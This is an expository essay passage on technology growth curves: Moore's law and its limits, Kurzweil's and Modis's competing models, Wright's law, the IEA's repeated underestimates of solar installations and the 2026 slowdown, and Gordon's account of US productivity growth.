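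In a simple model where each component has a probability d of a fatal flaw, a fraction of about e^(−nd) of chips with n components will work. The cost per working component is then proportional to e^(nd)/n, which is lowest at n = 1/d. Moore put the lowest-cost number of components per chip in 1965 at 50, which in this model means a flaw in one component out of 50. He expected the number to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975. He had drawn his trend line through only five points, according to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's page on the origins of Moore's law.

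The forecast came true. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore split the 65,000-fold rise in components per chip since 1959 into three factors. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had raised density about 32 times. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness" in circuit design, such as using less of the surface for insulation between components. The newest memory chips had almost no wasted space, so he thought cleverness could contribute another factor of four at most. He saw no near limit for the other two factors, and concluded that doubling would slow to about every two years by 1980.

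Growth in the number of components per chip slowed, as Gordon Moore had predicted. He foresaw the slowdown by identifying a part of the growth that had a limit he could calculate, which fitting a curve to the total could not have shown him. Later writers often give the doubling time as 18 months, but that figure came from his Intel colleague David House and referred to computing speed.

### The techniques that ran out

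For thirty years, shrinking transistors made them faster as well as cheaper. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out why in 1974. If engineers cut every length in a transistor, and its operating voltage, to 0.7 of the previous value, the transistor takes up half the area. The energy to switch it is proportional to its capacitance times the square of the voltage, so it falls to 0.7³, or about a third. The transistor can also switch 1.4 times as often, so its power consumption halves. Twice as many transistors therefore fit in the same space and produce the same total heat.

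Chip clock speeds rose from about 5 million cycles a second in 1981 to 2 billion in 2000. But a transistor needs a high enough threshold voltage to turn fully off, and at room temperature, lowering that threshold by 60 millivolts can increase the leakage current up to about tenfold. By about 2005, engineers could no longer reduce the operating voltage in proportion to transistor size. Faster chips would have produced more heat than a fan could remove, so clock speeds levelled off between 3 and 4 billion cycles a second. The fastest desktop chips today briefly reach about 6 billion.

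Manufacturers then used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. This works only as far as programmers can divide up the work. If a fraction p of a program has to run in sequence, n cores speed it up by

1 / (p + (1 − p)/n)

which engineers call Amdahl's law. With p = 0.1, 64 cores run the program 8.8 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than 10 times faster. Cores help much more when the amount of data grows with the machine, as in searching the web or processing images. If the parallel part of the job grows in proportion to the number of cores, the same 64 cores do 57.7 times as much work.

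Transistors kept shrinking, but engineers had to change their design. In older designs the gate, the electrode that turns the transistor on and off, lay on top of a flat channel and controlled very short channels poorly. In 2012 Intel began selling chips in which the channel stands up as a fin with the gate on three sides. In 2022 Samsung moved to channels that the gate surrounds completely, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC did the same in late 2025.

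Printing the pattern was a separate obstacle. The finest spacing a single exposure can produce is about 0.25·λ/NA, where λ is the light's wavelength and NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For the 193-nanometre ultraviolet light that chipmakers used from the early 2000s, this gives lines 36 nanometres wide. They could print finer lines only by printing one layer in several passes. Extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, lowers the limit to 10 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so the technology took decades to develop, and chipmakers began using it in mass production in 2019.

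Chip area has reached a ceiling too. Intel's first processor, the 4004 of 1971, measured 12 square millimetres. The machines that print today's chips expose at most 858 square millimetres at a time, and the largest chips for graphics and AI already use more than 800. Designers now join separate chips in one package or stack them. Flash memory makers have built upwards since 2013 and now sell chips with more than 300 layers. Stacking processors is harder because of heat. Moore argued in 1965 that heat would not be a problem because every component in a flat circuit is close to a cooling surface, but a stack lacks that advantage.

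The remaining large source of gains is specialisation. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs 67 trillion calculations a second on ordinary 32-bit numbers. It performs nearly 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers, in units that do little except multiply matrices. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed, and newer chips use 4-bit numbers. Two more halvings would reach one bit, so this technique also has a limit.

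### Density and price today

The 4004 had 2,300 transistors. Each of the two chips in Nvidia's Blackwell processor (2024) has 104 billion, an average of one doubling every 2.1 years. Blackwell's successor, Rubin, which Nvidia presented in January 2026, has 336 billion in one package.

Density has grown more slowly than the number of transistors per chip, because chips also became larger. TSMC's newest process fits about 300 million transistors into a square millimetre of its densest logic, compared with about 190 per square millimetre on the 4004, so density has doubled every 2.6 years on average. Recent growth has been much slower. By TSMC's figures, a typical mix of logic, memory and analogue circuits is only about 1.5 times denser in its late-2025 process than in its 2020 one, whereas doubling every two years would have made it more than six times denser. On-chip memory cells did not shrink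 between TSMC's 2020 process and its main 2023 process.

Price-performance is also improving more slowly. At launch prices, Nvidia's best consumer graphics card offered about 3 billion 32-bit calculations a second per dollar in 2010 and 52 billion in 2022, a doubling every three years. The top card of 2025 also offered 52 billion. AI chips have done better by using fewer bits per number, but some of that gain can't be repeated.

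Clock speed is the clearest example here of a capability that stopped growing. Computer users hardly noticed, because smartphones, cloud computing and the training of large neural networks all came after that growth stopped.

### Kurzweil's five paradigms

The inventor Ray Kurzweil built a general theory on this kind of succession. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy on 49 machines from across the twentieth century. The machines spanned five "paradigms": electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil accepted that each paradigm follows an S-curve and expected Moore's law to end by 2019. But he argued that a new paradigm took over each time, so the envelope curve across paradigms kept rising. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

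His envelope rose faster than an exponential. The doubling time had fallen from three years before 1950 to about one year by 2001. To explain this, Kurzweil assumed that computing power per dollar is proportional to knowledge about building computers, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to all the computing people do. These two assumptions give exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, which he called double exponential growth. His data fitted

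calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6·3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

From this he predicted that around 2023, $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain, which he put at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. The best consumer graphics card on sale that year gave about 9 × 10¹³ per $1,000 in 2001 dollars, or 7 × 10¹⁴ counting simple 8-bit operations, which are closer to what he had in mind. His forecast was too high by a factor of between 30 and 200. Because his curve is so steep, this amounts to a delay of only four to seven years, but the delay is growing. His formula implied that computing power per dollar would be more than doubling every year by 2023, but it was doubling about every three years. His forecast that a supercomputer would reach the same level by 2010 was closer. One did in 2013, partly because governments were willing to pay for bigger machines.

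### The mathematics of a chain

Whether a chain of S-curves adds up to an exponential depends on the sizes of the steps and the time between them. Suppose technology number n has a ceiling of 10ⁿ and reaches half of it at time nT. The total performance is then

X(t) = Σ 10ⁿ / (1 + e^(−r(t − nT)))

Moving forward by T turns each term into ten times the term before it, so X(t + T) = 10·X(t) exactly. The growth rate varies within each interval, but the total rises tenfold every T years for as long as the chain lasts, so it grows exponentially at an average rate of ln(10)/T. This requires only that each technology grow faster than the envelope during its own early phase. If T is 10 years, the rate is 0.23 per year, or 26% compounded annually, and the total doubles about every three years. Doubling every two years requires a tenfold successor every 6.6 years.

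Other chains behave differently. The table starts each one at 1 and gives it a first successor, ten times better, after ten years.

| Year | Tenfold steps, every 10 years | Equal steps of 9, every 10 years | Tenfold steps, each wait twice the last | Steps of 10×, 3.2×, 1.8× and so on, every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 28 | 100 | 56 |
| 70 | 10 million | 64 | 1,000 | 96 |
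| 150 | 10¹⁵ | 136 | 10,000 | 100 |

If each successor adds the same amount of performance, growth is linear. Performance rises by 0.9 a year indefinitely, while the percentage growth rate falls towards zero. If the waits between successors double, performance after t years follows a power law, (1 + t/10)^3.32. It has no ceiling, but its growth rate falls from 33% a year at the start to 3.3% after ninety years. If each successor multiplies performance by only the square root of the previous factor, the total gain approaches a hundredfold and the envelope is itself an S-curve. If the waits halve, from 10 years to 5 to 2.5 and so on, infinitely many successors arrive within twenty years, and growth is hyperbolic.

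All of these chains are identical for the first ten years, and every technology in them saturates. A technology's flattening is therefore no evidence about which chain it belongs to. Successors have always arrived so far, but that does not show how long the next one will take.

### Modis's objections

Modis, the physicist whose work on S-curves is discussed above, was one of Kurzweil's most persistent critics. Some of the objections in *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006) concern method. Kurzweil supported his exponential fits with high correlation coefficients, but two lines with completely different slopes can be perfectly correlated. Kurzweil also wrote of approaching the "knee" where an exponential turns upward, but an exponential has no knee, and where one seems to appear depends on the scale of the graph.

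Modis objected most strongly to the data for a separate chart, which showed ever shorter gaps between milestones in the history of life and technology. Kurzweil took the lists of milestones from two of Modis's articles. Modis had compiled 14 lists, and he wrote that one consisted of his own guesses and that he had supplied the dates for another. Kurzweil added a fifteenth, an average of 13 of the others, and presented them all as independent sources. This discredits the milestone chart as evidence of acceleration, but it doesn't affect the data on the 49 machines, whose speeds and prices are matters of record. Kurzweil did, however, choose which famous machines to include.

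Modis also argued that the envelope itself saturates. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) gives the example of the chemical elements, which chemists discovered in four waves that together trace one larger S-curve. Such envelopes do exist, as the last column of the table shows, but it is hard to know when one is near its top, and Modis's own forecasts did badly. In 2012 he judged that transistor counts could rise at most eightfold. The reference point on his chart was a processor with 3.1 billion transistors, which implies a ceiling of about 25 billion. Apple's M1 Max, a laptop chip, had 57 billion in 2021. He also repeated an earlier forecast that Internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, but it is now above 90%.

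The choice of events is also a problem for Modis. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update of his milestone forecasts, he pointed out that an exponential trend implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018. He saw none, and his logistic curve predicted the next one around 2033. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, now counts artificial intelligence as that milestone and dates it to 2023. He assumes that all milestones matter equally, so the jump in complexity at each is inversely proportional to the wait for the next. He fits a bell-shaped curve, the slope of a logistic, to the results. The curve peaks at about the present, and he expects the next cluster of milestones around 2050.

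The fit looks excellent, but the last few points determine almost all of it, because the jumps grow by a factor of more than 10,000 from first to last. The last wait in the data, from the Internet in 1995 to AI in 2023, is 28 years. If Modis had dated AI to 2012, when neural networks first clearly beat other methods at recognising images, the wait would be 17 years and the last jump about 65% larger, with much less sign of a peak. Korotayev, an anthropologist who studies long-run patterns of this kind, also thinks the supposed singularity is an inflection point after which change slows. That is a reasonable guess, but there is too much freedom in choosing and dating milestones for these lists to settle it.

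### What each doubling costs

Chipmakers' research spending is better evidence about the waits between successive technologies. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They estimated the "effective" number of researchers by dividing the combined research budgets of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment makers by the wage of skilled workers. Density grew by a steady 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, so output per researcher must have fallen 18-fold, halving about every ten years. Other ways of counting the industry's research give declines of 8-fold to 26-fold.

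Bloom and colleagues describe this with a model in which the growth rate of density, A, depends on research effort, S:

growth rate of A = α·S·A^(−β)

Here α is a constant and β measures how quickly progress gets harder as A rises. For chips they estimate β at 0.2, so each tenfold rise in density makes further progress about 1.6 times (10^0.2) harder. A can grow at a constant rate only if research grows too, and A's growth rate settles at the growth rate of research divided by β.

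If research had stopped growing when density was rising 35% a year, the next tenfold gain would have taken 8.4 years instead of 6.6. The following gains would have taken 13, 21 and 33 years. Each wait is 1.6 times the last, so density follows a milder version of the power law in the table. If research grew by 3% a year, density would eventually grow by 15% a year and double every 4.6 years. With research growth of 1% a year, density would eventually double every 14 years.

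Money limits how long research can keep growing. A factory for the most advanced chips costs more than $20 billion, and by an industry rule of thumb the cost doubles about every four years. At that pace a single factory would cost $1 trillion in about 23 years, so before then either costs have to grow more slowly or the steady growth in density has to end. Kurzweil's model avoids this limit by assuming that a unit of knowledge is as easy to gain late in the process as early on, which the chip data contradict.

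An early reply in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argued that the result was unsurprising. Density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added some 32 million times as many components as the first, and naturally took more people. On this view, each researcher now achieves far more than before. The reply is fair as a comment on the word "harder", but it does not change how long each doubling takes. A chain of technologies grows exponentially only if each step multiplies the last, so what matters is the effort each doubling takes.

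Other economists dispute the finding for research in general. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) reports that American firms obtain more patents per unit of research than they used to, and that the link between a firm's patents and its productivity has stayed fairly steady. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay on an earlier version of this work, says patents per research dollar have risen about 50% since 1977. It attributes slow growth to markets that no longer reward the most productive firms. The argument is somewhat persuasive for the economy as a whole but much less so for chips, because transistor density is a physical measurement and customers have bought denser chips as fast as manufacturers could make them.

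Bloom and colleagues also found that chips were the easiest case they studied. Their β for corn yields is between 4.5 and 7.2, more than twenty times the figure for chips. Output per chip researcher fell quickly mainly because the industry kept hiring to meet fast-growing demand for computing. Exponential progress in chips depended on a growing market as much as on the supply of ideas.

### Landauer's limit

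Physics sets one ceiling that applies to every future chip of the ordinary kind, whatever its transistors look like. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = k·T·ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Experimenters confirmed the limit in 2012 with a microscopic bead that could sit in either of two positions. Ordinary logic gates erase information constantly. A gate that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, for example, usually leaves no record of what the inputs were.

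Nvidia's Blackwell chip uses about 0.2 trillionths of a joule to multiply two 8-bit numbers and add the result to a total. This is some 70 million times the theoretical minimum energy for erasing a single bit. That ratio overstates the room for improvement, because each multiply-and-add takes several hundred gate operations. Allowing for that, the chip still uses roughly 100,000 times the minimum energy.

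Conventional chips cannot use most of this headroom. Signals must be much stronger than the random motion of electrons, or bits will flip by accident. Charging the wires takes even more energy. One micrometre of wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 0.2 femtofarads, and charging it to 0.7 volts takes about 10⁻¹⁶ joules, or 34,000 times Landauer's limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that current types of chips could become about 200 times more energy-efficient, with wide uncertainty. If efficiency doubles every two and a half years, close to the pace since 2000, chips would reach that ceiling in about 19 years.

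A successor technology could in principle go below Landauer's limit, which applies only to erasing information. A "reversible" computer keeps enough of its intermediate results to run each step backwards, and so recovers most of the energy. Engineers have built small reversible test circuits, but these circuits lose energy when they run fast, and nobody has yet made one that competes with an ordinary processor.

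## Solar power and forecasts that flattened the curve too early

Most solar panels use silicon, as computer chips do, and their cost has fallen almost as persistently. In the 1960s, forecasters of aircraft speed expected it to keep rising just before the rise stopped. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy, made the opposite mistake with solar power. For about two decades, its best-known report projected that annual installations would stay roughly level. They rose from about 1 gigawatt (GW) in 2004 to more than 600 GW in 2025. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of five square kilometres of panels in full sunshine. Installations are falling in 2026, and the IEA expects them to be no higher in 2030 than in 2025.

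### Two decades of flat lines

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, charted the solar projections from 13 editions of the IEA's annual World Energy Outlook against the capacity the world actually added each year. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth?* (2017), each projection started near the latest actual figure and then stayed almost level or fell. Each new edition started from a higher point, but the projections never sloped upward to match the trend. Hoekstra remarked that every edition since 2002 had assumed the industry would hardly grow or would even shrink.

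Business Insider reported a projection from early 2016 that solar additions would be about 50 GW a year and decline from 2017. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) criticised another, in which additions gradually fell to 90 GW a year by 2035. The table compares these and three other projections with what happened.

| IEA report | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook of 2012, central scenario | Total capacity of just over 600 GW in 2035 | Total passed 600 GW in 2019 |
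| Projection current in early 2016 | About 50 GW added a year, declining from 2017 | About 75 GW in 2016 and 100 GW in 2017 |
| Outlook of 2018, central scenario | Additions falling to 90 GW a year by 2035 | More than 600 GW in 2025 |
| Outlook of 2022, net-zero scenario | Additions peaking at 657 GW in 2040 | 605 to 664 GW in 2025 |
| Outlook of 2025, current policies | About 540 GW a year until 2035 | More than 600 GW in 2025, about 550 GW expected in 2026 |

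The 2022 row is the most surprising, because that scenario describes a world that cuts its net carbon emissions to zero by 2050. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, writing in pv magazine, compared every edition from 1993 to 2022 with later events. They found that the IEA had projected total energy demand quite accurately and that its large errors were in renewable power, above all solar. (Counts of solar capacity differ by 10% or more, partly because some organisations rate a plant by the direct current its panels produce and others by the alternating current it feeds into the grid.)

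### Scenarios and forecasts

The IEA replies that its outlooks contain scenarios, not forecasts. Evans and Nam (2025), in an analysis for the climate news site Carbon Brief, explain the two main scenarios. The Stated Policies Scenario includes policies that governments have announced and the IEA thinks they will probably carry out. The Current Policies Scenario includes only what is already law. A flat line for solar therefore means installations would stay level if governments did nothing more. This defence has some merit, since much of the growth before about 2015 came from subsidies that Germany, China and others introduced or extended after the projections appeared.

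It has two weaknesses. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey pointed out the first in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. If policy alone had driven the growth, keeping the same policies should have sustained it, but the projections showed growth stopping at once. Koomey suspected that the IEA's model contained arbitrary limits on how much solar power a grid could absorb.

The IEA also made the same error in reports that it does call forecasts. Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed?* found that the agency's five-year forecasts for renewable power up to 2016 repeatedly showed growth dropping in the first year and then holding steady, while actual growth rose. In 2020 the IEA forecast that the world would add 1,092 GW of renewable capacity of all kinds between 2022 and 2026. It raised this to 1,496 GW a year later and, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA's renewables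 forecast grows 76% in two years*, by another 424 GW in 2022. The world is on course to add about 2,200 GW in the last three of those five years alone.

AEI's *Hits and Misses*, an essay on the study by Lopez and colleagues, points out that a scenario can also be too implausible to be useful, even if nobody offers it as a prediction. In 2019 a group of scientists and investors asked the IEA to revise its outlook. Axios' *IEA's reports spark a metaphysical debate over the energy future* (2019) reported that some critics feared low projections would discourage investment and so become self-fulfilling, and that several experts rejected the idea. The effect cannot have been strong, because installations have since risen about fivefold.

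### Wright's law

In 1936 the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of building an aeroplane fell as manufacturers built more of them. In its general form, Wright's law is

C = A·X^(−b)

where C is the cost of one unit, X is the total number of units ever made, and A and b are constants. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whether the doubling takes a year or twenty. Koomey gives a fall of 20 to 25% per doubling for solar panels, which corresponds to a b of 0.32 to 0.42.

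World solar capacity grew from about 40 GW at the end of 2010 to about 2,800 GW at the end of 2025, a seventyfold rise, or slightly more than six doublings. If the cost of large solar plants had fallen by 20% per doubling, it would have reached 0.8^6.1, or about 26% of its 2010 level. At 25% per doubling, it would have reached 17%. *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports that it fell to 12%, which implies a drop of about 29% per doubling.

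The law also shows a flaw in the flat projections, which required solar power to become much cheaper without annual demand growing. At the end of 2018 the world had about 500 GW. If it had gone on adding 100 GW a year for twenty years, as the central scenario roughly assumed, the total would have reached 2,500 GW and the cost would have fallen by 40 to 50%.

Cheaper panels attract more buyers, whose purchases make panels cheaper still. How fast this loop runs depends on how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose that a 1% fall in price raises yearly sales by about ε%, so that sales are proportional to C^(−ε). Substituting Wright's law gives

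dX/dt = k·X^(bε)

where k is a constant. If bε equals 1, total production grows exponentially. If it is below 1, production keeps growing but at a falling percentage rate, and if it is above 1, growth is hyperbolic. With b at 0.32, exponential growth requires an ε of about 3, which is a very strong response. Solar power probably had one for a time, because subsidies were growing and because it became cheaper than coal and gas power in one country after another. The equation has no ceiling, so it cannot show when buyers will have enough.

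### Which cost formulas forecast best

Wright's law might fit the past well and still forecast badly. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested its forecasts against those of five other formulas on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer. Each technology had between 10 and 39 years of cost and production data. The researchers fitted each formula to the data up to a past date, forecast every later year in the data and measured the errors, then repeated this for other dates.

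One alternative was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year regardless of production. Another, Goddard's law, makes cost depend on the current year's output, as it would if savings came only from larger factories. The other three combined these ideas or delayed Wright's law by a year. Wright's law forecast best overall, and Moore's was close behind. Goddard's did worse over short periods. The formula that combined Wright's and Moore's fitted past data very well, but its forecasting errors were so large that Nagy and colleagues dropped it.

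An earlier suggestion by the economist Devendra Sahal explains the near-tie. If total production grows exponentially at rate g and cost falls exponentially at rate m, then cost also follows Wright's law, with b = m/g. From 2010 to 2025, solar costs fell about 14% a year and total capacity grew about 28% a year, both as continuous rates, which gives b = 0.5. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially for almost all 62 technologies, so their data could hardly distinguish the two laws.

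Wright's law and Moore's law would make different predictions if solar installations levelled off. If the world installs 600 GW every year from now on, total capacity will double in about five years and double again in the following nine. Wright's law, with costs falling 20 to 25% per doubling, predicts a fall of about 40% over those 14 years. Moore's law, extended at the recent rate, predicts a fall of 86%.

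Nagy and colleagues used Moore's law to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar systems. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. They estimated that electricity from large plants cost about two-thirds as much, which implies 4 cents in 2020. The world average for large plants that year was about 5.7 cents, somewhat higher than forecast but well within the range. Their sample probably makes all the formulas look more accurate than they are, because it includes only technologies with at least ten years of production data, which excludes most failures.

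Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, applied this approach to the whole energy system. They tested their method on past data for more than 50 technologies and estimated a range of future costs for solar, wind, batteries and other technologies. They compared three scenarios and found that a rapid switch away from fossil fuels would probably save trillions of dollars, even without counting climate benefits. They also collected 2,905 projections of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020, from the models that climate researchers use. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and none exceeded 6%, but costs actually fell 15% a year.

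This is strong evidence that the models were too cautious about cost. It is weaker evidence about installations, because Way and colleagues assumed a growth path for those. In their fast scenario, solar keeps growing at its recent rate for about a decade before it slows. Lower costs make that growth affordable, but grids, permits and electricity prices also affect how fast solar can be installed.

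### National S-curves

The best case for an earlier ceiling comes from individual countries. In *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*, Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021) fitted S-curves to each country's wind and solar growth and identified the countries where growth had stopped accelerating. At its fastest, solar power typically added 0.6% of a country's total electricity supply each year, and between 0.4% and 0.9% in the middle half of countries.

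Half of the scenarios that limit global warming to 1.5 °C required global solar generation to grow each year by more than 1.4% of total electricity supply, and a quarter required more than 3.3%. Countries that started later moved through the early stages faster but did not reach higher peak growth rates, which counts against the idea that latecomers can overtake the pioneers by buying cheap panels. In the Chalmers press release *Expansion of wind and solar power too slow to stop climate change*, Cherp suggested that the speed of expansion might have natural limits.

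The solar figures are now out of date. *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (pv magazine, 2026) reports an IEA estimate that solar plants generated 600 terawatt-hours (TWh) more in 2025 than in 2024. That increase is about 1.8% of the world's electricity, which is three times the typical national peak and higher than the increase that half of the 1.5 °C scenarios had required.

Spain shows how a national curve can mislead. Its government cut solar subsidies around 2010, and solar power then stayed at about 3% of the country's electricity until 2018. An S-curve fitted then would have matched the data almost perfectly, with a ceiling at 3%. But panels became cheap enough to sell without subsidies, and Spain now gets nearly a fifth of its electricity from them. According to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), Spain installed a record 14 GW in 2025. The 3% was the ceiling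 for solar power at 2010 prices, and those prices kept falling as production grew to supply other countries, as Wright's law predicts.

World growth can also accelerate when no country's growth picks up again after slowing. Suppose cumulative installations in every country follow the same logistic curve, with r = 0.5 a year, but countries start at different dates. Yearly installations peak in year 10 in one country, year 15 in two, year 20 in four and year 25 in eight. The table shows yearly installations as multiples of one country's peak.

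| Year | 1 country | 2 countries | 4 countries | 8 countries | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| 15 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 6.8 |
| 25 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

In year 20, three countries are past their peak and four more have just reached it, yet world installations have quadrupled in a decade. The growth ends abruptly when there is no larger group of countries left to start installing solar. The number of countries is limited, unlike the series of new techniques in chipmaking, which has no known end.

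Actual growth has been much more uneven than this. The IEA reports that thirty countries installed more than 1 GW of solar in 2025, almost twice as many as in 2020, but China installed over 60% of the world total. In late 2025, the data scientist Hannah Ritchie wrote in Sustainability by Numbers' *Will oil and gas consumption keep rising through 2050?* that world installations were unlikely to have peaked, but that when China did slow down, the other growing markets would be too small to make up the difference.

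### The fall of 2026

Solar installation in China slowed within months. Until mid-2025, solar developers there received a fixed payment for their electricity. From June 2025, new plants had to compete in auctions and sell on the open market, usually for much less. Developers rushed to finish projects before the deadline, so some installations that would otherwise have come later were completed in the first half of 2025.

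Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) reports that the research firm BloombergNEF expects China to install 243 GW in 2026, down 37% from 383 GW in 2025. On 30 November, BloombergNEF cut its 2026 world forecast to 556 GW, from 649 GW in August. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) gives the IEA's latest figures, in which world installations fall 14%, from 634 GW in 2025 to 547 GW in 2026, the first drop in more than a decade. China's expected drop of 140 GW is larger than the world's drop of 87 GW, so the rest of the world should still install more in 2026 than in 2025.

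For once, the IEA's forecast was too high. In October 2025 it expected installations to slow only slightly between 2026 and 2028, according to pv magazine USA's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). Growth was already slowing by then. Yearly installations grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to counts by the trade association SolarPower Europe reported in PV Tech. Astral Codex Ten, which uses Hoekstra's chart to argue against people who expect AI progress to level off, was therefore wrong to describe solar deployment as growing at the same rate every year.

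Some of the decline is a one-off effect of the Chinese deadline. World installations similarly stalled in 2018, when China suddenly cut its solar subsidies, and then grew sixfold by 2025. But the decline also has a more lasting cause. Solar panels in one region all produce most at midday, so each new plant competes mainly with existing ones. With enough plants, the midday price falls to zero or below, and grid operators order plants to switch off, which the industry calls curtailment. pv magazine's *Solar approaches 3 TW, but the industry faces new challenges* (2026) describes such prices and curtailment as routine in the countries with the most solar power. Both have spread from Asia to Brazil and much of Europe.

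Batteries can move midday solar power into the evening, and their cost has fallen about 90% since 2010, the same as solar. India now requires new large solar projects to include storage. The amount of solar power a grid can use therefore depends partly on batteries, which have their own Wright's law curve.

Forecasts for the next few years differ widely. The IEA expects 632 GW of installations in 2030 and BloombergNEF expects 658 GW, both close to the 2025 figure. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer expected 1,000 GW a year before 2030 and perhaps 3,000 GW in the 2030s. In a presentation, Mélodie de l'Epine (2026), of the IEA's solar research programme, argues that the world cannot reach 1,000 GW a year until markets in Africa and Latin America develop. The IEA's record is a reason to doubt its flat forecast, but BloombergNEF's agreement makes this one more credible than the IEA's earlier ones.

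### What a known ceiling tells a forecaster

Solar power supplied about 8.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, or some 2,800 TWh, so it can grow only about 12-fold before it matches that year's total. Solar generation grew by 27% in 2025, and at that pace it would reach the total in about ten years. Exponential growth at the 2025 rate therefore has to end by about the mid-2030s, or a year or two later if electricity use keeps rising, which is a firmer deadline than most forecasters in the earlier cases could have set.

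The limit gives a poor estimate of when growth will begin to slow, because solar power may stop well short of it. If generation follows a logistic curve from its present level and growth rate, the inflection point comes in about 2034 with a ceiling of 100% of today's electricity, about 2031 with a ceiling of 50%, and 2027 with a ceiling of 25%. The ceiling depends on the cost of storage, power lines between regions, and whether factories can shift their work to midday. De l'Epine estimates that more than ten countries will probably get over 20% of their electricity from solar in 2026, so the ceiling is at least that high in sunny or well-connected places.

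The limit isn't fixed either, because electric cars and heat pumps turn demand for petrol and gas into demand for electricity, and cheap solar power encourages people to buy them. The IEA's 2022 net-zero scenario has 15,500 GW of solar capacity in 2050, more than five times today's. A scenario from LUT University in Finland, where Lopez and colleagues work, has 63,400 GW, with solar supplying 69% of all primary energy. Its figure is that high because it uses solar electricity to make hydrogen and synthetic fuels for ships, aircraft and steelworks.

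If solar capacity grew fastest in 2025, half the rise was complete by then, and a logistic curve fitted to today's data would level off at about 5,600 GW. The IEA instead expects 3,600 GW of additions between 2026 and 2031, which would bring the total to about 6,400 GW with installations still running above 600 GW a year (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*).

Solar power has not yet been transformative, since it supplies about 2% of the energy people use, including transport and heating. But total solar capacity would keep growing for decades even if yearly installations stopped rising. Panels last about thirty years, so if the world installed 540 GW every year, as in the IEA's flat scenario of 2025, it would eventually have about 16,000 GW, enough to generate about half the electricity it now uses.

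## World economic growth and whether it depends on successive inventions

Individual technologies level off, but the economy as a whole has kept growing. Output per person in the United States rose by about 1.9% a year from 1860 to 2007, while canals, steam railways and piston aircraft came and went. Economists disagree about whether this growth depends on inventions as important as electricity, and about whether more such inventions will come.

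### Gordon's one-time inventions

The economist Robert Gordon suspects that rapid growth was a single episode. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012) and *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he distinguished three industrial revolutions. The first brought steam engines and railways, the second electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water, and the third computers and the Internet. He thought the second mattered most, and that its inventions took about a century to have their full effect.

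Many of its benefits could come only once. In 1885 the average North Carolina housewife walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water, and after piped water ended that work, no later invention could end it again. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet airliner by 1958 and has not sped up since. Gordon matched these changes to the growth of US output per hour worked:

| Period | Growth per year | Gordon's explanation |
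|---|---|---|
| 1891–1972 | 2.3% | Second revolution and its spin-offs |
| 1972–1996 | 1.4% | Those benefits fade |
| 1996–2004 | 2.5% | Internet and cheap computers |
| 2004–2012 | 1.3% | Those benefits fade too |

In 2012 American workers produced $53.90 of output an hour. They would have produced $49.60 if the 1972–1996 trend had continued, and $83.20 if the faster 1948–1972 trend had continued. By this calculation, the productivity revival brought by the Internet closed only about 13% of the gap between those two trends.

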